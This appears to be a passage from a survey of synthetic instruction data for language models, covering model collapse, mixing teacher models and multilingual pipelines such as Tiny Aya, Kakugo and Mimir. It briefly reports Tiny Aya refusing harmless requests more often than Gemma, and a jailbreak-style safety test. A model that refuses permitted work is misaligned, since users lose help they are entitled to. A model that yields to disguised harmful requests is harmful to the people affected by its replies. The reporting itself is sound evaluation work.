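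Correctness also mattered little. When the researchers stopped checking the physics answers, the share of wrong ones rose from 3.3% to 43.2%, but the student's accuracy rose by 0.3 points. The check had also removed questions that the teacher rarely solved, so dropping it brought back hard questions along with wrong answers. On the same set of questions, unchecked answers lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The harm from losing hard questions can therefore cancel the benefit of filtering out wrong answers.

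### The argument that training on model output narrows the data

*Model collapse* is the idea that models degrade when each generation learns from the output of the last. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple version of the argument with four premises.

1. Each model learns only from a sample of M items that the previous model produced.
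2. The sample is finite, so it can miss rare items. An item with probability q is missing with probability (1 − q)^M.
3. The new model reproduces the sample's frequencies exactly, so it never produces a missing item.
4. The process repeats indefinitely, and no outside data enter.

Under these premises, items can disappear but can't return, so with probability 1 the data eventually consist of one item repeated. Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for normal distributions, whose variance shrinks to zero when each generation refits the mean and variance to a sample from the previous one.

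The argument proves that collapse eventually happens but gives little indication of how fast. By a standard calculation for this kind of resampling, the chance that two random items differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/M each generation. With M = 10,000, that chance would take nearly 7,000 generations to halve. Rare items disappear much faster. An item with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation. Losing such items would barely change an average over pairs, such as mean embedding distance.

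The third premise also fails for real models, which generalise from their samples and make mistakes of their own. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text produced by the previous one. Without any original data, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so probably added to the narrowing.

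### The reply from accumulating data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reject the premise that new data replace the old. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the original and all the earlier ones. The larger dataset explained only part of this difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old data with as much new synthetic text as the combined dataset contained.

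They also prove the point for linear regression. If data are replaced, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations, n. If data accumulate, the error by generation n is at most proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the total is 10 units with replacement and at most 1.55 with accumulation.

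Diversity can decline even when error is limited. In an experiment with images of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. The "real" stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that experiment shows the value of keeping the original data but doesn't compare human text with synthetic text.

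The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* lists definitions including error that grows without limit, variance that shrinks to zero, and the loss of particular kinds of data. *Position* (2025) points out that the same results can count as collapse under one definition but not another. Gerstgrasser and colleagues rule out unlimited growth in error under their conditions, while the missing glasses fit Shumailov and colleagues' description of early collapse, in which rare features disappear first.

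### One round of teaching

In most instruction pipelines, a teacher writes the data once and the student's output never returns to the training set. The conclusion that all variety must disappear does not follow here, because it assumes endless rounds of training on model output. A single round can still lose rare requests or styles, and selection can remove more of them. The teacher may also have learned from earlier models' text, in which case this round is not really the first.

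In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) measured the effect of a single round on eight English fact-checking and question-answering datasets. They kept the number of examples fixed and replaced human-written ones with GPT-3.5's. Replacing up to 90% did little harm, but replacing the last 10% lowered performance considerably. Including as few as 125 human-written examples in a set of 5,000 reliably improved performance. This resembles the benefit of keeping original data in the collapse experiments, but it could have a simpler cause. The test questions came from the same human-written datasets, so a few human examples may have taught the student those datasets' conventions, such as how long an answer should be.

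### Whether several teachers prevent narrowing

Schaffelder and Gatt tested whether a mix of teachers protects against narrowing in a single round. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers from different sources to the same set of English prompts. The table shows the results with small teachers. Variety is 100 × (1 − self-BLEU), measured within single answers and across 100 answers.

| Source of the answers | Perplexity on human text | Variety within answers | Variety across answers | Embedding distance |
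|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 0.955 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 11.04 | 73.1 | 53.7 | 0.957 |
| Four models, including Llama | 6.88 | 75.5 | 53.0 | 0.953 |
| People | 4.34 | 76.6 | 52.1 | 0.968 |

With four teachers, the student predicted human text better and kept its variety of wording within each answer. But its answers were no more different from one another, and the differences in embedding distance were not significant. A 70-billion-parameter student scored 58.9 for variety across answers with four teachers of similar size, compared with 55.1 with a single teacher and 58.4 before training, but its embedding distance didn't change. Several teachers therefore preserved some variety in wording, but there was no evidence that they preserved variety in meaning.

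The number of teachers may not be the cause of the improvement. The single teacher was always a Llama model, and for the results in the table it was the student's own starting model. Data from one unrelated teacher, such as Qwen, might have helped as much as the mix. A fairer test would be to train a separate student on data from each of the four teachers and compare the results with those from a mix of the same size.

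Chen and colleagues found that mixing passages from several models slightly improved both diversity and performance, but they tested this only in pretraining a 350-million-parameter model. In the arbitration study, by contrast, the student trained on data from randomly mixed teachers had the least varied vocabulary of all the trained students.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed dataset among different numbers of models and trained the models on their own output for ten rounds. Performance held up better in the long run with more models. This supports keeping many different models in use, but it doesn't show that a single student model's output stays varied after one round of training on data from several teachers.

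Mixing teachers can also affect safety. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the 70-billion-parameter student harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards, and an LLM judge rated the harmfulness of its replies from 1 to 5. Using four teachers instead of one lowered the average rating from 3.39 to 2.51 when the teachers were small, but raised it from 2.13 to 2.94 with the largest teachers. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may each have consistent rules about what to refuse, and that combining their answers gives the student conflicting signals.

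## How released models combine the steps

Developers who release a model have to decide how to do every step, from sourcing prompts to discarding examples. Their reports show how the steps fit together at full scale, but rarely include separate tests of each step.

### Tiny Aya's pipeline

In early 2026, Cohere Labs released Tiny Aya, a family of 3.35-billion-parameter models for 70 languages. Salamanca and colleagues collected existing instruction datasets and used translation to fill in missing languages.

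The researchers chose a translator for each language separately. They had Command A Translate and DeepSeek-V3 translate a sample of text into every language, then compared the results using xCOMET and AfriCOMET, a similar measure for African languages. They put special tags around each prompt so that the translator would translate it instead of following it.

They translated both prompts and answers for datasets with good answers, and only the prompts for the rest. Before collecting new answers, they edited some conversational prompts for naturalness, culture and difficulty, as Mora and colleagues had tested. For each language, they used whichever of Command A and DeepSeek-V3 translated into it better to make these edits. Translation scores are a convenient but perhaps unreliable guide to editing ability, since GPT-4 was much better at polishing text than at translating it in Li and colleagues'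 experiment.

For part of the data, Gemma 3 27B, Command A and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote an answer in the target language, and Command A merged the three answers. Salamanca and colleagues chose Command A for its balance of language ability, safety and cost. They told it to write only safe and helpful answers, so the merging step also served as a safety measure.

The researchers then mixed the data in four ways. In the general mix, 13.8% of the data was in English, 38.9% in other European languages, 10.0% in African languages and 9.1% in South Asian languages. A mix for South Asia raised the share of South Asian languages to 30.7%, but English also rose, to 46.2%, because much of the data existed only in English. The researchers trained a separate model on each regional mix and combined its parameters with those of the general model.

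### Tiny Aya's results

The table compares the general model with two slightly larger ones. For the two sets of open-ended requests, GPT-4.1 rated each answer on accuracy, naturalness, coherence and how well it followed instructions, and the score is the average on a scale of 0 to 100. The translation score is chrF, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Languages | Tiny Aya | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
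|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (mDolly) | 66 | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Difficult requests (mArenaHard) | 66 | 67.4 | 65.8 | 76.7 |
| School mathematics (GlobalMGSM) | 35 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| Knowledge (Global-MMLU) | 42 | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| Translation from English (Flores) | 66 | 43.5 | 38.9 | 36.1 |

Tiny Aya was best at everyday requests and translation, but behind on knowledge and mathematics. Its scores also varied less between languages. On everyday requests, their standard deviation was 6.2 points, compared with 24.9 for Gemma and 18.3 for Qwen. In African languages, though, it solved 39.2% of the mathematics problems, about twice as many as Qwen3.5 (20.9%) and Gemma (17.6%).

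Salamanca and colleagues used ratings instead of win rates because a model can have a high win rate and still write poorly. Early versions of Tiny Aya won over 90% of comparisons with Gemma in Welsh simply because they could write Welsh at all.

Two of the tests may favour Tiny Aya. The researchers translated the open-ended test prompts with the same systems they had used for the training prompts, so Tiny Aya had been trained on similar wording. They also judged safety with Command A, which had generated many of the training answers. Command A rated 91.1% of Tiny Aya's responses to harmful requests as safe, averaged over ten languages, and 88.7% of Gemma's. Tiny Aya also refused more harmless requests in English than Gemma did (10.4% against 3.6%).

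### Pipelines built differently

Four other projects combined the steps differently. Devine and colleagues built Kakugo with a single teacher. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.78-billion-parameter model for English and Danish, using only data they judged legally permissible. In *Soro*, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) adapted Gemma 3 to Tajik for use in schools in Tajikistan. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model for 35 languages, including all official EU languages.

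| Model | Source of prompts | Translator | Answers | Prompt edits | Filters and repairs | Human checks of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | Existing datasets | Command A Translate or DeepSeek-V3 | Three teachers, merged | Three kinds, on some prompts | Quality and difficulty filters on translation data | None reported |
| Kakugo | Themes, situations, web texts, an English dataset | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 120B | Half made longer or harder | Format and length | None reported |
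| Mimir | Existing datasets, text collections | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 31B, or the original text | None reported | Audit, repair, second audit | None reported |
| Soro | Textbooks, Wikipedia, reference works | None for instruction data | Gemini 2.5 Flash | None reported | Corrections after the human audit | Several hundred examples |
| EuroLLM-22B | Public datasets | None reported | Several teachers, best of N | None reported | Duplicates, format, reasoning text | None reported |

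Kakugo relies least on existing prompts. The teacher expanded broad themes into topics, and it also generated situations in which someone might use an assistant and wrote prompts for them. For up to 10,000 web texts in the target language, it wrote requests to translate, summarise, improve or classify the text, or to answer questions about it. Many of the first prompts were short and simple, so the teacher rewrote a random half to be longer or more complex.

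The same teacher translated 15,000 English conversations. Devine and colleagues discarded any translation with less than 0.75 times or more than 25 times as many tokens as the original. The upper limit is meant to catch translations that repeat themselves endlessly. It is so high because tokenisers split text in rare scripts into many small pieces, which makes even a correct translation long. Each translation also had to be a correctly formatted list of messages, which removed some other failures.

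Mimir's pipeline repairs faulty answers where it can. Gemma 4 31B audited 1,001,551 English conversations from OpenHermes, a public dataset, and accepted 460,695 (46.0%) unchanged. In another 457,400 (45.7%), it replaced a flawed answer and the replacement passed a second audit. The remaining 83,456 (8.3%) were beyond repair. Discarding every flawed conversation would have kept about half as many. The same model wrote and audited the repairs, so it may have approved its own mistakes.

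Schneider-Kamp and colleagues translated only the ordinary language in these conversations into Danish, leaving code, formulas, answer labels and the order of speakers unchanged. If they repaired an English answer, they translated it again so that the mistake would not remain in the Danish version.

For other examples, the pipeline took a document written by a person, removed passages or shuffled paragraphs, and used the original text as the answer. An auditor could check these answers exactly, because they had to match the source word for word. The researchers also looked for tasks that partly trained versions of the model failed, such as using tools or summarising in Danish, and generated examples of those tasks.

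Soro's developers had very little Tajik conversation data, so they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 40,000 examples, each based on a passage from a textbook, an encyclopaedia article or similar material. The passages supply facts about Tajik history that the teacher model would otherwise have to recall, and they tie the prompts to what pupils study.

Native speakers then checked several hundred examples for factual errors, unnatural language, an unsuitable teaching style and traces of the source material. They found few bad examples, which they corrected or removed, but Liashkov and colleagues don't give a rate. An audit of this size can help validate the method, but it leaves most of the dataset unchecked. If 2% of the examples were faulty and the reviewers checked 400, they would fix about eight and leave nearly 800 in the other 39,600. During the pilot in schools, Liashkov and colleagues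 saw the model sometimes make mistakes about very specific local subjects, such as regional geography.

EuroLLM-22B's developers used selection rather than Tiny Aya's fusion. Several open models answered prompts from public datasets, and a reward model chose the best answer. The developers added other public instruction data, deleted any reasoning before the final answers, and removed duplicate prompts and badly formatted examples, which left about 10.6 million examples. English made up 60% of these, other languages 20%, and code, mathematics and science the rest. An earlier model in the series relied more on filtering. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) describes cutting 4.5 million instructions to 1.95 million by removing duplicates and filtering for complexity and readability. These totals don't show how much each filter removed.

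### Model calls per example

The next table uses the steps in each pipeline to estimate how many model calls it needs to make one example. This gives a rough comparison of how much compute the pipelines use.

| Pipeline | Type of example | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | Translated prompt and answer | 1 |
| Tiny Aya | Translated prompt, three answers, merging | 5 |
| Tiny Aya | The same with two prompt edits | 7 |
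| Kakugo | Translated conversation | 1 |
| Kakugo | Generated from a topic | about 1.8 |
| Mimir | Audited English conversation | about 2 |
| Mimir | Danish translation of it | 2 more |
| Soro | Generated from a passage | 1 |

Kakugo uses about 1.8 calls per prompt (1/3 + 1/2 + 1), because one call produces three prompts about a topic, half the prompts need another call for rewriting, and each needs one for the answer. In Mimir, an unchanged conversation needs one audit, and a repaired one needs an audit, a new answer and a second audit. The figure for Soro assumes one example per call. EuroLLM-22B requires an answer and a reward score from every teacher in the pool, but the size of the pool is unclear.

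These differences grow with the number of languages. With 10,000 prompts in each of 70 languages, a pipeline with seven calls per example makes 3.5 million more calls than one with two. Calls also differ in price, with merging costing more than answering, for example, and a human audit may cost more than all the calls together.

Only Kakugo reports its costs. Devine and colleagues generated 10 to 50 million tokens per language at $0.60 per million, or $6 to $30 per language. The final datasets had 34,000 to 50,000 examples, so each example cost less than a tenth of a cent. Training took one to five hours at about $1.30 an hour.

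### Why final scores don't credit single steps

Suppose that a pipeline uses a set of steps A, and let S(A) be the score of the student trained on its data. The effect of step i within this pipeline is

Δᵢ = S(A) − S(A without i)

A comparison with a rival model gives S(A) − S(rival) instead. That difference also includes the effects of every other difference between the models, such as pretraining, the tokeniser and the amount of data. For example, Tiny Aya's developers balanced its tokeniser across its 70 languages and ended pretraining with instruction data in all of them. Either choice could explain its even performance across languages just as well as the edits or the merged answers could.

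A pipeline can also raise the total score despite containing a harmful step. If choosing the translator added 2 points, editing the prompts lowered the score by 1 and merging the answers added 3, the pipeline would gain 4 points but would do better without the edits. Steps can overlap too. If a better translator and a naturalness edit removed the same awkward phrases, leaving out only one of them would change little, so each would look useless.

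Mimir v1.5, the model's second version, averaged 63.0 on ten Danish tests, compared with 53.1 for Qwen 3.5 9B, a model five times its size. But the repaired OpenHermes conversations and their translations made up only 2.3% of the tokens in the first version's training data. About two thirds of the lead over Qwen comes from two tests of judging and correcting Danish grammar. The training data included sets built for these tasks, so training on those tasks is a more likely cause of the lead than the repairs.

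Mimir's average on English tests rose from 69.0 to 77.8 between its two versions, after the developers replaced faulty datasets with repaired ones. They also added 46% more tokens per pass, trained for another 1.2 million steps and changed the training method, so the improvement can't be attributed to the repairs alone. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of their instruction data.

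Soro's gains are just as hard to attribute to a particular training stage. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% on Tajik tests, compared with 50.4% for the original Gemma 3, and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 62.3%, compared with 55.8%. Each model trained on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik text before training on the 40,000 examples, and the reported averages don't separate the two stages. Much of the training data and the questions in two of the six tests came from school textbooks. That suits a model meant for schools, but the gains may be smaller on other subjects.

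EuroLLM's developers came closer to a fair comparison when they retrained their older 9-billion-parameter model on the new instruction data, which kept the model size fixed. But the new version also started from a base model with further training on long texts, and its dataset changed in several ways at once.

Testing each step by leaving it out would take little compute for a model as small as Tiny Aya. Each of its fine-tuning runs took less than a day on 16 GPUs, or at most 384 GPU-hours, so testing three steps would add at most 1,152 GPU-hours. Only some of these runs would need new data. For example, the three teachers' separate answers already exist, so the developers could train on one of them instead of the merged answer. Filters are easy to test if developers keep the rejected examples. The framework of Greco and colleagues stores these with their scores and the checks they failed,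 which would be enough to rebuild the unfiltered dataset.

### Comparisons that isolate one choice

Kakugo has the most informative tests of its data. Devine and colleagues trained the same student, IBM's Granite 4 Micro, on different parts of the data in 14 languages. Within each language, every dataset except the one in the last row had the same number of tokens. The first three score columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two give chrF++ scores for translation.

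| Training data | Reading | Knowledge | Topic classification | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 33.7 | 66.5 | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| Prompts from topics | 39.8 | 34.4 | 65.6 | 29.9 | 18.5 |
| Prompts from web texts | 43.1 | 33.5 | 67.1 | 36.3 | 18.1 |
| All generated prompts | 42.8 | 34.4 | 66.7 | 34.2 | 18.8 |
| Translated conversations | 41.6 | 34.0 | 62.2 | 32.8 | 18.3 |
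| Generated and translated | 42.4 | 34.1 | 65.5 | 35.3 | 18.4 |
| The same, partly replaced by reasoning | 41.7 | 33.5 | 65.6 | 38.3 | 18.2 |
| All data, no token limit | 48.8 | 35.3 | 74.9 | 44.9 | 30.7 |

When the number of tokens was held equal, adding translated conversations to generated ones improved only translation into English and slightly lowered the other four scores. Prompts based on web texts did as well as any mixture on reading and classification. Devine and colleagues recommend combining several sources because no single one was best at everything, and the table supports this. Their stronger claim, that translated data combined with reasoning works better than any one method, holds in the table only for translation into English.

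Even that exception depends heavily on one language. Replacing some of the other text with reasoning raised the average score for translation into English by 3.0 points, but more than half of that gain came from Sinhala, where the score rose from 6.2 to 29.9. The student had scored 29.3 in Sinhala before training, so the reasoning prevented damage more than it taught a skill. Training also damaged translation from Bengali, where using only prompts from topics cut the score from 53.5 to 0.7. A student trained only on Bengali answers may reply in Bengali when asked for English. The web-text prompts included translation requests, and the reasoning seems to have been mostly in English, so both could have helped the student keep answering in English.

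Across all 54 languages, the full dataset, which was several times larger, raised scores by 13.1 points on translation from English and 9.9 on reading. It helped least where the student was already good. In Telugu, the trained model beat the original on only one of five tests. In a blind comparison, one native speaker each of Galician, Javanese and Yoruba also preferred most of the trained model's answers.

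Liashkov and colleagues tested only one change in Soro by itself, and they made it after training on the data. They combined the parameters of the Tajik model with those of the original Gemma 3 in a ratio of about 80 to 20, which raised the average score by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger. They chose the ratio using the same tests that they report, so the gain on new questions may be lower.

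In Tiny Aya, combining each regional model's parameters with the general model's made the regional model safer. Salamanca and colleagues also report that the regional models beat the general model at translating from English, by an average of 1.7 chrF points for African languages and 5.5 for South Asian ones. Their scores for individual languages don't match these averages. In the eight South Asian languages they list, the regional model averages 39.6 and the general model 40.4, with most of the shortfall in Tamil. In the ten African languages, the regional model leads by 0.9 points.

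Salamanca and colleagues do not report results for a version of Tiny Aya without the choice of translator, the prompt edits or the merged answers. They took the edits from experiments by Mora and colleagues and the merging from experiments by Khairi and colleagues. In Khairi and colleagues' experiments, merged answers helped a 111-billion-parameter student more reliably than a 7-billion-parameter one, and Tiny Aya is half the size of the smaller student.
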